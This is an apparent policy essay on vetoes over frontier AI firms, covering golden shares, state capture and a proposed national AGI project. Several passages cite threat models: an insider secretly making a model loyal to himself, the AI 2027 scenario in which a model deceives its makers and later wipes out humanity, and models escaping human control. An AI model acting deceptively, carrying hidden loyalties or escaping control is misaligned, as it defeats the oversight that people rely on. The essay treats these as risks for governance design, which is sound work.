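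The Fable 5 case suggests that officials can shut down models much faster than they can restore them. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order, and De Mooy says the shutdown of its frontier models lasted nineteen days. Stopping quickly and restarting slowly makes sense if the model is dangerous, but it is very expensive if the first report was wrong. The delay also gives officials leverage over a firm that badly wants permission to restart.

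Researchers disagree about how much vetoes slow a country's response to economic shocks. Gaviria, Panizza and colleagues found that countries with strong political constraints recovered quickly. *Political Institutions and Economic Performance* found that recovery from forced devaluations depended more reliably on how broadly a leader was accountable than on obstacles to policy change. Both studies measure economic recovery, which is much slower than the spread of a cyberattack, so they are weak evidence about whether a firm could get urgent permission in time.

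A veto that prevents every compromise could also encourage the kind of power grab it was supposed to prevent, because long deadlock tempts people to go around the rules. Tsebelis expects judges and civil servants to make more decisions when legislators can't, and thinks a presidential system that can't solve its problems may fall to a military regime. On a smaller scale, a president whom a founder has blocked for a year might turn to emergency powers, and many voters would sympathise.

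### Which decisions suit a veto?

A public veto works best on decisions that are rare, visible, hard to reverse and safe to refuse. It works badly on frequent decisions, because each request is a new chance to bargain, and on steps meant to make a system safer.

| Decision | What happens if the government refuses? | Does a public veto suit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | The weights stay private | Yes |
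| Removing a major safeguard | The safeguard stays | Yes, for a short list |
| A new military use | The army does without it | Yes, if held outside the defence ministry |
| Adding a safeguard or withdrawing a model | A possibly dangerous model stays in use | No |
| Routine updates | Users keep the old version, faults included | No |
| How a chatbot discusses politics | Officials influence its opinions | No |
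| Choosing executives | Officials influence who runs the firm | No |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and remove its safeguards, and a firm can't recall copies after publishing them. Wrongly blocking publication is therefore easier to correct than wrongly allowing it. But officials and a leading firm could use a veto over publication to suppress competitors who publish their weights, and those competitors are a check on the leading firm. The veto should therefore depend on what the model can do, and apply equally to everyone.

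Engineers adjust safeguards constantly, and it isn't always obvious which changes weaken them. A filter that blocks fewer requests may be less safe, or it may only have stopped blocking harmless chemistry questions. A veto over every adjustment would be unworkable and easy to abuse. The veto could instead cover a short list of safeguards set in law, such as the refusal to help with illegal surveillance or to hide instructions from auditors. Neither a founder nor an official could then remove one without the other's consent.

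Military use is harder because the government is the customer. If the Pentagon held the public veto over new military uses, it would be approving its own requests, so under the absorption rule the veto would add nothing. The public veto would have to belong to a body that might refuse the Pentagon, such as a bipartisan congressional committee. The private veto is the firm's right to decline the work or set limits in the contract. Anthropic's experience shows that this right is only as strong as the firm's ability to withstand punishment for using it.

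A firm and a legislature could each have the right to refuse a new kind of use, such as letting a model choose targets, before the army adopts it. After that, the firm would have no right to disable the system remotely, and a founder who secretly kept the ability to do so would be breaking the contract and probably the law. This could address most of the Pentagon's fear that a company might sabotage software the army relies on.

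None of these vetoes would stop a chief executive from misusing the strongest model inside the firm before asking anyone for permission. In Forethought's scenario, that is when an insider makes the model secretly loyal to himself. A veto over release or military use gives outsiders a chance to find the loyalty later, but only if they can examine how the firm trained the model. Officials with a right to information could look earlier, and they would have much less to bargain with, because that right alone wouldn't let them delay the firm's business.

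## What have golden shares done in practice?

Governments have held golden shares in dozens of large companies since the early 1980s, and officials have mostly done very little with the veto these shares give them. For AI firms, the exceptions matter more, and the wording of the shares explains much about them.

A golden share is a special share written into a company's articles of association (in America, its charter), the rules that bind its directors and shareholders. A government that is selling a state company or approving a takeover adds the share to the articles and keeps it. The articles list decisions, such as selling a major asset, that have no legal effect unless the holder agrees. The list normally includes any change to the list itself, because otherwise the other shareholders could vote to remove it. Some articles set a date when the share expires, and the government can give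 it up earlier.

### Britain, where most of them lapsed

By December 1987 the British government held special shares in twelve companies it had privatised, including British Gas and Rolls-Royce, according to *Golden Shares* (1987) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Each share had a face value of £1 (Hansard, 1996).

When the government sold Jaguar, the carmaker, in August 1984, the company's articles barred any investor from holding more than 15% of the shares. Shareholders can ordinarily change such a rule with three-quarters of the votes cast, but the golden share let the trade secretary veto any change to this one. A minister said in Hansard (1986) that the aim was to protect Jaguar from unwelcome takeover bids in its first years as an independent company, and that the share would lapse at the end of 1990.

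Ford and General Motors both became interested in Jaguar in 1989. The government gave up its golden share in the company fourteen months early, and Ford bought Jaguar. The year before, BP had bought Britoil, a North Sea oil producer in which the Treasury held a share that let it outvote all other shareholders on control of the board. The Treasury agreed not to use that power after BP gave assurances about Britoil's operations in Scotland. So officials were already trading a veto for promises in 1988, though these were public promises about the company's own business.

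Ministers rarely refused anything outright. In 1996, however, the government made clear that it would use its golden share in National Power, an electricity generator, to block a bid by the American utility Southern. But an unused veto can still have an effect. The government held golden shares in twelve regional electricity companies until the mid-1990s, and within two years after it gave them up, all but one of the companies had new owners, according to the Financial Times' *Golden shares*. Other shares mattered so little that the Treasury, which still held fourteen, at first had trouble remembering the number, The Independent reported.

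Most of the shares lapsed because ministers had never meant them to last. In late 1987, according to letters published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, ministers distinguished shares that kept defence or strategic companies under British control from shares that protected newly sold firms while they adjusted to the private sector. They put Amersham International, which made radioactive materials for medicine and research, in the second group and presumed that its share would go "sooner rather than later". A later ministerial answer in Hansard lists 32 companies, 22 of them regional electricity and water suppliers, where the share had expired or ministers had given it up. The government still holds golden shares in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, which do defence work.

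This record is reassuring, but the ministers who held these shares were selling state industries because they thought governments ran companies badly. A party that wanted to control companies might have behaved quite differently. The shares also protected managers more than they restrained them, because they reduced the threat of a takeover, which helps discipline managers. At SpaceX or Meta, the founder's votes already make a hostile takeover practically impossible, so a British-style share would add nothing.

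### The European rulings

The European Union's founding treaty bans restrictions on moving capital between member states. The European Commission, which enforces the treaty, sued Portugal, France and Belgium, arguing that golden shares put off foreign investors. The *Opinion of Advocate General Dámaso Ruiz-Járabo Colomer* (2001), written by an adviser to the European Court of Justice, found golden shares lawful in themselves, provided they did not discriminate against citizens of other member states. When the judges decided all three cases on 4 June 2002, they also considered how much discretion each scheme left to officials.

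Portugal capped foreign holdings in privatised banks, insurers, energy firms and transport firms, and required the finance minister's approval for any stake above 10%. The European Court of Justice ruled against both measures. It found the cap plainly discriminatory and rejected Portugal's financial interests as a reason for the approval rule.

France had kept a golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. The economy minister had to approve any holding above a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company, and he could block the sale of four subsidiaries. In *Commission v France* (2002), the European Court of Justice accepted that securing oil supplies was a legitimate aim. It objected that the only condition on the minister's power was a general reference to the national interest, so investors couldn't know when he would refuse. France had offered to limit the approval rule to holdings that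 might disrupt its oil supplies, but the European Commission thought the offer inadequate.

Belgium's golden shares covered two energy companies that owned pipelines and gas storage. Each company had to notify the energy minister before selling a major pipeline, pledging it as security or putting it to another use. The minister then had 21 days to object. Two non-voting government representatives sat on each board. They had four working days to ask the minister to annul any board decision they thought conflicted with national energy policy, and their request suspended the decision. If the minister did not act within the next eight working days, the decision became final.

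The European Court of Justice upheld this scheme in *Commission v Belgium* (2002). The court noted that the companies did not need prior approval for their decisions and that the minister had to act quickly to oppose one. His power covered only strategic assets and the management decisions that affected them, and he had to give formal reasons, which a court could review. The Commission had suggested replacing the veto with precise rules for the whole industry, but the judges thought that would restrict the companies more.

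The French veto over Elf's subsidiaries, like the Belgian one, only let the minister object to decisions the company had already taken. The court still struck it down because nothing limited the minister's reasons for objecting.

I would be cautious about treating the Belgian scheme as proven. Belgium told the Commission in September 1998 that it had never used these powers, so they were untested against a minister who wanted to abuse them. Such a minister would have had some room, because the government could widen his grounds for intervening by rewriting the energy policy he was supposed to protect. The judges were protecting foreign investors and had no reason to think about power grabs, but the same rules help with both. A minister who has to give reasons within three weeks and defend them in court will find it hard to punish a company's owners for their politics.

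The Commission said later that month that it would examine ten more golden shares, according to Agence Europe's *Commission examines ten "Golden Share" cases* (2002). In May 2003 the court ruled against Britain's share in BAA, the airports company. It rejected Britain's argument that the share was a matter of ordinary company law, which buyers accepted when they invested. In the EU, at least, a government can't escape review by putting its powers in a company's articles of association instead of a statute.

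Volkswagen had no golden share, but a German law of 1960 had much the same effect. No shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes, however many shares they owned. Important decisions needed more than 80% of the votes, where German companies normally need 75%. Lower Saxony held about a fifth of the votes, so it could block any important decision alone. The state and the federal government could also each appoint two members of the supervisory board, the body that picks the managers. In October 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled against the combination of the voting cap and the 80% rule, and against the right to appoint board members. Germany repealed the cap and the appointment right but kept the 80% rule, and in 2013 the European Commission lost a second case over it.

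Lower Saxony still has two seats on the twenty-member board. Workers' representatives have ten, so together they have a majority, and both groups care a good deal about keeping factories in the state open. The state has real influence over the company's strategy because it has about a fifth of the votes and a reliable ally. In a frontier AI firm, the government's ally might be a founder.

Few governments gave up control as readily as Britain did. *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2008) found that at the end of 2000, after the largest wave of privatisation in history, governments still controlled 62.4% of the privatised companies studied. Civil law countries such as France and Germany tended to keep large blocks of shares, while common law countries such as Britain used golden shares. Legal tradition made no difference when both methods were counted together.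 Government influence was more common in countries with proportional elections and centralised political authority.

The 62.4% counts companies that a government could control, whether or not it does, so a company with an unused golden share would presumably count too. But the study still suggests a risk that officials will replace share ownership with other forms of control. If a law forbids officials from owning shares in an AI firm but doesn't cover special vetoes, officials who want influence will probably ask for the vetoes.

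### U.S. Steel

The American government got its golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Nippon Steel buy the company. President Biden had blocked the takeover on national security grounds in January 2025. In June President Trump amended that order to keep the ban in place unless the companies signed a security agreement matching a draft the government had sent them (White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*). The companies signed, and the sale closed that month. According to the law firm Cravath, the government can't sell the share and earns nothing from it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called it "perpetual".

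Article VI of U.S. Steel's June 2025 charter, quoted in full in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, lists ten kinds of action that need consent. The table shows most of them.

| What needs consent | Until | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the company's name, headquarters or home jurisdiction | No end date | Nothing changes |
| Buying a competitor of any importance in the United States | No end date | Nothing changes |
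| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant | June 2027 | The company must keep the plant going |
| Closing, idling or selling any other plant | June 2035 | The company must keep the plant going |
| Cutting or delaying promised investment | No end date | The company must spend the money |
| Cutting base salaries | June 2030 | The company must keep paying them |
| Letting average prices fall more than 15% below a market index for six months | No end date | The company must charge more |
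| Failing to follow officials' recommendations on trade actions | No end date | The company must do as officials recommend |

Only the vetoes in the first two rows just stop the company from acting. In the other rows, a refusal obliges the company to do something, and the last is an order in the form of a veto, because the company may not "fail to follow" a recommendation without consent. Some of these powers are less sinister than they look. Nippon had promised the investment to win approval for the takeover, and someone needs to enforce a buyer's promise. The plant clauses also have exceptions for temporary idling and for events outside the company's control. But a price floor and a duty to follow officials' advice go well beyond enforcing a buyer's promises.

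The charter gives the right of consent to Trump by name, or to his designee, while he is president, and otherwise to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House told Spotlight PA (2025) that the share belonged to "whoever the president is", which the wording contradicts. The difference may be small, because the next president will appoint the people who run both departments. But the departments would at least have to write to each other, which would leave a record.

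The government can also appoint and remove one director (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). Trump used this right on 20 November 2025 in a *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), naming David Shapiro, the Commerce Department lawyer who had presented Intel with its terms that August. He also made William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, his designee for the vetoes. Each man would lose his role at U.S. Steel if he stopped working for the federal government. The letter cites a later version of the charter than the one from June, so some details may have changed.

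### What happened at Granite City?

In September 2025 U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, probably in November. Newsday reported that the company would keep paying the roughly 800 workers, who would maintain the plant in case things changed. The company may have thought this did not count as closing or idling the plant. It reversed the decision within weeks.

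Several parties took credit for the reversal. The White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (WTTW News, *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing*, 2025). Nikki Budzinski, a local congresswoman, attributed the reversal to pressure from her side (Transport Topics, 2025). The United Steelworkers (2025) said it had challenged the company's excuse about a slab shortage, called political leaders and planned a rally of hundreds of members.

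U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, later denied that Trump had vetoed anything. He told CBS News that nothing in the golden share stopped the company from doing what it wanted, but conceded that "we would have to get approval to close a plant" (*CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*). In April 2026 he said the share had not changed the company's strategy (Semafor, *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off*, 2026). By then the company had restarted a blast furnace at Granite City and hired about 400 people, which it attributed to customer demand (*U. S. Steel Restarts Granite City’s Blast Furnace B*, 2026).

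Burritt may be right that nobody signed a refusal, and the White House may also be right that a threat changed his mind. Asked a year after the sale whether the government had used the share, Lutnick answered "a little bit". He described the government's approach as "noses in, fingers out", and said that Burritt could ring him or the president and settle things in a short conversation (CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*). Unlike a formal veto, a phone call usually leaves no document that a journalist or a judge could read. Counting formal vetoes, which are rare nearly everywhere, will therefore miss much of the influence.

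I think the outcome at Granite City was probably good for the town and possibly fine for the company. But it took the government little effort, and that matters for an AI firm. The government reversed a management decision in under a month by mentioning a power it didn't have to use. The company's chief executive then praised the arrangement in public, and he has good reason to, since he will need the government's consent again. Other people now plan around the share too. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the share was complicating the steelworkers' union's contract talks with both U.S. Steel and its rival Cleveland-Cliffs.

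### One per cent in China

Months before the U.S. Steel deal, Senator Lindsey Graham promised a bill to bar companies with a "Chinese golden share" from American stock exchanges. He meant the small stakes, usually 1%, that Chinese state funds hold in subsidiaries of internet companies.

In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, one of them a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance that holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The stake came with one of the subsidiary's three board seats, which went to an official from the regulator. In January 2023 the same fund, through another company, took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary linked to its video and web browser businesses, and a state-linked director reportedly joined that board too. Techdirt notes that TikTok suggests ByteDance's golden share applies only to the Douyin subsidiary,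 not to the parent company or to TikTok abroad.

One director in three can't outvote the other two, so the seat's power depends on any extra rights that come with it. The clearest evidence comes from Weibo, a social network listed in New York, whose subsidiary sold a similar 1% stake in 2020. Weibo told American investors that the state's director could veto certain decisions about content and some future fundraising. According to press reports, ByteDance's state director has a say over investment plans and who runs content review, but the company hasn't published the terms.

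Nobody outside these companies can say how much the golden shares changed. The Chinese government could already withdraw a licence, fine a company or have an app taken down, and the platforms censored heavily before 2020. Officials may still have wanted board seats because a director hears about a plan before the company acts on it, whereas a regulator usually finds out later. The companies may also have preferred having one official on the board because it is more predictable than a sudden campaign against the whole industry, such as the one that cut the market value of Chinese technology companies by hundreds of billions of dollars from late 2020.

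China's experience is a poor guide to what a 1% stake would do in a country with independent courts, but it does suggest that the size of a stake is almost no indication of the influence that comes with it. The US government's stake in Intel is almost ten times as large and came without a board seat.

### What if the official doesn't answer?

The vetoes over Belgium's pipelines and U.S. Steel are drafted in nearly opposite ways. The U.S. Steel column is based on Article VI of the June 2025 charter, except for the entries on the board seat and the record of use.

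| | Belgian pipelines | U.S. Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for refusal | A threat to energy policy, with written reasons | None stated |
| Deadline | 21 days for assets, at most about 12 working days for board decisions | None stated |
| If the official says nothing | The company goes ahead | The company can't go ahead |
| Government seats on the board | Two, without votes | One director |
| Known use | None by September 1998 | A threat over Granite City |

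The most important row is probably the one on what happens when the official stays silent. An official who can block a decision by leaving a letter unanswered can wait for the firm to offer something, and judges find it much easier to review a written refusal than a delay. Officials have very little opportunity to do this if they must act by a deadline, give reasons and defend them to a judge. A few weeks may not matter to a steel company, but an AI firm would pay a lot for a quick answer, and a veto that is for sale can be worse than no veto.

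Under the Belgian default, though, a founder who wants to publish a dangerous model only has to wait for the deadline to pass without an answer. For the few decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, I would make the firm wait for an answer but let it ask a judge to decide once the deadline has passed. Neither the official nor the founder could then get their way by waiting.

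The U.S. Steel list suggests checking whether the firm could comply with a refusal of consent by doing nothing. A ban on publishing weights without consent passes this test, but a ban on ending a military contract without consent fails because the firm would have to keep performing it. The clause most likely to go unnoticed is one that forbids the firm from failing to follow officials' safety recommendations. Well-meaning legislators might write it to restrain a reckless founder, but a later government could recommend that the model stop criticising the government.

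Government representatives on the board could help against a founder in a way that the vetoes can't. Even a representative without a vote, as in Belgium, could see that a chief executive was assigning most of the firm's computers to a project nobody could explain. Their usefulness depends on whom they answer to. Shapiro works for the president's administration, so he is well placed to warn it about Nippon Steel but not to warn anyone else about the administration.

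Golden shares have another limit, which hardly matters for steel. U.S. Steel's charter makes anything done without consent void. That works for a merger or the sale of a plant, because such a deal depends on legal recognition, but a court can't undo the publication of a model's weights or a secret loyalty in the same way.

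## What if insiders and officials act together?

A public veto protects people from a firm's insiders, and a private veto protects them from officials, but only if each holder is willing to use it against the other. If the holders are allies, two vetoes protect people no better than one, because neither ally will block what the other wants. In joint capture, insiders and incumbents use a firm for a shared end. In the earlier example of a firm with a public veto, most of the remaining risk came from a 5% chance that a common cause would corrupt both groups.

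An alliance also helps each side get past checks it would face alone. A founder who wants an army to use secretly loyal models has to get them past military testers, and a president who wants obedient AI has to get it past the firm's engineers. If they cooperate, the president can order the army to buy the models and cut testing short, while the founder removes the models' refusals and gives the president's staff early access. Legal remedies fail too, because prosecutors who answer to the president leave the founder alone and the firm doesn't challenge officials' requests in court.

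Most joint capture would be much milder than that, and it needn't start with a plot. When Nvidia's board brought back Jensen Huang, the Justice Department was still investigating possible export violations at a Singapore company linked to the scandal, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. But President Trump said his attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. He conceded that the previous week's fall in the stock market had "probably" affected his thinking. Nobody has shown a corrupt bargain, but the administration was investigating the case while its leader, like Nvidia's shareholders, wanted the share price to recover.

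An alliance can start from either side, or one person can hold both roles.

| Form | What changes hands | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| A firm buys the state | Money, jobs or favours, in return for laws and decisions | Prosecuting bribery, or electing other officials |
| A state buys the firm | Shares, contracts or protection, in return for obedience | A later government that gives up its hold |
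| One person is both owner and official | Nothing, so there is no deal to expose | Rules on conflicts of interest, or losing one of the roles |

### Firms that bought laws

The best evidence on firms that buy laws comes from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. In 1999 the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development surveyed companies in 22 countries that were moving from communism to markets. The survey asked firms about their own dealings with officials, whereas earlier research on corruption mostly relied on outside experts' opinions.

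Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000), in *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2003, used the answers to separate three practices:

- State capture is paying officials privately to shape laws, decrees or regulations.
- Influence is shaping the same rules without such payments, thanks to a firm's size, its ownership ties to the state or its regular dealings with officials.
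- Administrative corruption is bribing officials to bend existing rules when they apply them.

In countries the researchers called capture economies, officials sold advantages to individual firms on a large scale. Firms that paid to shape the rules in these countries grew substantially faster than comparable firms, but paying brought few direct benefits where the practice was rare. Ordinary bribes to bend the rules brought no particular benefit anywhere.

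This hurt the other companies. Over three years, the whole business sector grew about ten percentage points less in capture economies. Other causes may explain part of that difference, since a country with weak courts can have both slow growth and officials who take bribes. The firms also reported their own payments, and some probably lied.

The buyers were mostly new private companies competing against large, state-linked firms left over from communism. New firms with insecure property rights were almost twice as likely to buy laws as those with better protection. Hellman and colleagues conclude that these firms were paying officials for security that the state should have given everyone. A frontier AI firm that can't tell from published rules whether it may release its next model has a similar reason to seek allies in government. Clear rules may therefore reduce capture by insiders as well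 as by officials.

The old state-linked firms didn't need to pay for influence because they had it through their size and connections. They also had safer property rights and faster growth. This may be the more important finding for AI firms, because a government stake would create the same kind of connection without anyone breaking a law.

*State capture and development* (Dávid-Barrett, 2023) describes how businessmen in the 1990s, soon known as oligarchs, bought influence with kickbacks and promises of favours. Researchers now generally use "state capture" for close collusion between a government's leaders and a small circle of businesspeople, which is closer to joint capture. Such a circle tends to block reforms that would end its advantages.

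Russia shows how quickly the stronger partner can change. Vladimir Gusinsky's network, NTV, had supported President Boris Yeltsin's re-election in 1996. In July 2000 Vladimir Putin told business leaders that they had largely formed the state themselves and should not "blame the mirror", a remark Hellman and Kaufmann quote in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*. By then, police had raided Gusinsky's company and arrested him. The oligarchs had bought decisions from officials, but the officials still controlled the police. Founders who hope to use a president can expect the same problem, unless the police and army come to depend on the founders' software.

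### Owners who take office

A businessman can also take office himself instead of paying a politician. *Businessman Candidates* (Gehlbach and Sonin, 2004) compares this choice to a manufacturer's choice between making a part and buying it. Leland Stanford served as governor of California and later as a US senator while he was president of the Central Pacific Railroad.

In their model, a businessman and a politician each have a preferred policy, and each one's loss grows with the square of the distance from it. Suppose, on a scale from 0 to 100, that the businessman wants 80, the elected politician wants 40 and both care equally. They settle on 60. The businessman loses 400 (20²) because the policy is 20 points from what he wanted, and he pays the politician another 400 to compensate him for also moving 20 points. Lobbying therefore costs the businessman 800. If he held the office, he would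 set the policy at 80 and pay nobody, so he will run if he can win and the campaign costs him less than 800. If the two started 80 points apart instead of 40, lobbying would cost him 3,200.

If voters can hold candidates to their promises, all the candidates promise what the middle voter wants, and a businessman gains nothing by running. When promises don't bind, competition between businesses makes holding office more attractive to an owner, because a professional politician can play rival firms against each other and keep much of the benefit. Frontier AI firms that all need approval from the same few officials are in roughly the same position as those rival firms.

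Gehlbach, Sonin and Zhuravskaya (2010), in a later article with the same title, compared the model with elections for governor in Russia's regions. Businessmen ran in regions with less press freedom and less open government, where governors faced smaller consequences for breaking promises. But among those regions, professional politicians crowded out businessmen where the gains from office were especially large. Gehlbach and colleagues also argue that where institutions are weak, businessmen can bend policy whether or not they hold office, and run mainly to save the cost of lobbying. Keeping founders out of office would therefore not be enough to stop them from shaping the rules.

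### Elon Musk and the other donors

Elon Musk became a government official without being elected. He spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 elections. In January 2025 Trump put him in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency, an effort to cut federal spending. Musk still controlled SpaceX, which depends on government contracts, and xAI, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic.

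The White House said that Musk would excuse himself from any conflict of interest, which left him to decide what counted as one. In May 2025 Reuters reported that his team was using a customised version of xAI's Grok to analyse government data. If that is right, his team was choosing software supplied by his own firm, so there was no separate buyer who could refuse it.

It is much harder to show that Musk captured anything. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each got one with the same ceiling. By then Musk had left the government and quarrelled publicly with Trump. About a week after Musk left, Trump threatened to cancel his companies' contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, then backed down. The quarrel supports the view that such alliances are unstable. It also shows how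 dependent the government and SpaceX had become on each other, since neither could easily replace the other.

Other AI executives have mostly influenced politics with money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. Brockman also helped fund Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state laws on AI and started with more than $100 million in commitments. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a rival group, Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour more regulation.

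These gifts are legal and are not private payments to officials, so Hellman and colleagues would not have called them capture. The firms are also funding opposite sides, which gives each a reason to publicise what the other gets for its money. That protection would disappear if the firms wanted the same thing, such as a licence rule that kept newcomers out.

### A 5% stake for the public

Sam Altman first raised the idea of public shares in AI companies with Trump in 2025, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026). In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in the growth from AI. By June officials were discussing whether AI firms might hand over equity voluntarily. Trump told reporters that "pieces" of the companies could go to the American public in a kind of partnership.

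The 5% plan reported in July would put the shares in a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. The talks were at an early stage, and Congress would have to approve any deal, according to Moon.

Trump told TIME on 28 September that he would not nationalise the AI firms. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in that company. The day after Huang returned to Nvidia, Trump said he had also thought about a stake in Nvidia and that it was "probably not too late" (Mint, *Maybe I should do it*, 2026).

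The case for a public stake in AI companies is that AI may move a great deal of income from workers to a few companies' shareholders, and a public fund would send some of it back. If these companies become the most valuable in history, taxpayers should get more than a promise of future benefits. Shares would also give the public a lasting claim on profits, while a later Congress could cut a tax.

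The dividend might be small, however. If five firms were each worth $2 trillion, a 5% stake in each would total $500 billion. A fund that paid out 4% of that each year would distribute $20 billion, or about $59 per American. The firms would have to become many times more valuable before the dividend could replace anyone's wages.

However, the government would become both shareholder and regulator. An official who delayed a dangerous model would reduce the value of a public asset, and millions of people might receive smaller cheques. If a delay cut a $2 trillion firm's value by 10%, the public's 5% stake would lose $10 billion, and the firm's lobbyists would cite that loss to oppose the delay.

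A stake in the five leading firms gives officials a reason to protect those five from everyone else. A defender of the plan could fairly reply that the government already has an interest in their success, because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, but that tax applies to every profitable company, including newcomers. The stake's value is also visible every day, so politicians can take credit for it. In the TIME interview, Trump said the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion, and he repeated his view that regulation could put AI companies out of business. He opposed AI regulation before any such stake existed, so the interview doesn't show that ownership changed his mind.

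Around the time of the offer, OpenAI had agreed to the administration's request to limit the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government approved. The Financial Times described Altman's talks as an attempt to clear political hurdles, and Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, notes that a stake could improve relations with the administration and head off a public backlash. The offer may be generous as well as useful to OpenAI, but a firm that gives shares to the people who decide on its releases is doing something close to what the state-linked companies did in the 1990s.

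A different design could keep most of the gains without giving officials and insiders a common interest. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested taxing AI firms to pay for a universal basic income. If Congress prefers shares, it could put them in a fund that invests across the whole stock market, has no voting rights and answers to trustees from both parties. OpenAI's proposal goes partway, since its fund could also invest in the wider set of companies that use AI. Diversification would help most, because officials would have little reason to protect AI firms if only 3% of the fund were invested in them.

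### One national project

Joint capture would be easiest if there were only one firm to capture. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined proposals to merge the West's leading AI efforts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. Hadshar and Davidson considered three ways a merger would concentrate power.

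First, putting AI development into a single project would remove the competitors that could otherwise check its systems for secret loyalties, and give it more resources than any one firm would have. Second, the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, because a project without rivals wouldn't need to sell its best models to keep up. Third, the project and the White House would be less independent of each other, because the president could work closely with one project but not with ten firms.

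Congress could write checks and balances into such a project. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting it to the first stage of training and to safety tests, and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with private firms, which would adapt and sell them. They doubt that this arrangement would last. A firm with rivals has to sell good products to survive, but a monopoly shares its models only as long as its leaders keep to the policy.

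They call a merger "probably net bad" but stress that they are very uncertain. A single project might reduce reckless racing between American firms and be easier to protect from theft, but it might also provoke China to speed up and try harder to steal the models. Their conclusion depends heavily on believing that the government could secure and regulate several firms at once, and that the danger of AI systems escaping human control is fairly low. Someone who thinks that danger is much higher could reasonably accept more concentrated power for a slower race.

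*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a partial merger of this sort. After a leaked memo reveals that the leading firm's newest model may be deceiving its makers, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to jointly manage the firm. The story has two endings, each following a six-to-four committee vote. In one, the committee presses on, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, it slows down and people keep control of the AI, but the committee's few members gain enormous power.

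A joint committee that decides by simple majority is a much weaker check than giving insiders and officials a veto each. If the committee has five insiders and five officials and needs six votes, five united insiders have to win over only one official. If the rule required a majority of each group, they would need three. Even that rule fails when most members of both groups work together, and in this scenario neither a court nor the opposition has a vote on the committee.

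Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether to merge the firms but asks how to make a merged project safer. She wants a board of technical experts, with power from Congress to refuse the training of new models or wider permissions for existing ones. Staff could raise objections through a representative who kept their names secret, and somebody would have to resolve each objection, not just record it. Her list of emergencies to plan for includes an internal power grab. These measures are sensible against a reckless project leader but weaker against a president working with that leader, because since *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss the members of any board with a binding veto.

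### Warning signs and counterweights

Insiders and officials who capture a firm together will rarely leave a written agreement, so outsiders have to look for favours the two groups do for each other. Every such favour has an innocent explanation, so it is useful to ask who could check that explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Officials approve one firm's models faster than its rivals' | It submits better safety evidence | Rivals, in court, if the standard is public |
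| An investigation ends soon after a donation or a gift of shares | The evidence was weak | Opposition legislators who can read the file |
| An executive takes a government post and keeps his shares | Few other people understand the technology | Ethics officials he can't dismiss |
| Officials press rivals to merge with the leading firm | One site is easier to guard | Competition authorities and foreign governments |
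| The firm and a ministry choose the auditor together | Few auditors have the skills | An auditor neither of them chose |

Competing firms are probably the strongest safeguard against this kind of collusion. If each of three rivals had an independent 30% chance of finding and exposing a tampered model, there would be about a 66% chance that at least one did so (1 − 0.7³). A single project has no rivals, so the chance of a rival exposing it is zero. But a rival that needs the same official's approval for its own next model may keep quiet. A government that owned 5% of every leading firm would also be a shareholder in all the companies meant to expose one another.

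Opposition parties have the clearest motive to expose an alliance between a president and a founder. Three committees of the House of Representatives arranged to interview Huang about the national security implications of his case, even though the president wanted him back and the president's party had a majority there. That is encouraging, but it depended on members of the president's own party being willing to ask. The majority in Congress normally controls subpoenas, which compel testimony and documents. A law on frontier AI firms could give the minority party its own right to see test results, contracts and records of who used the strongest models, even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

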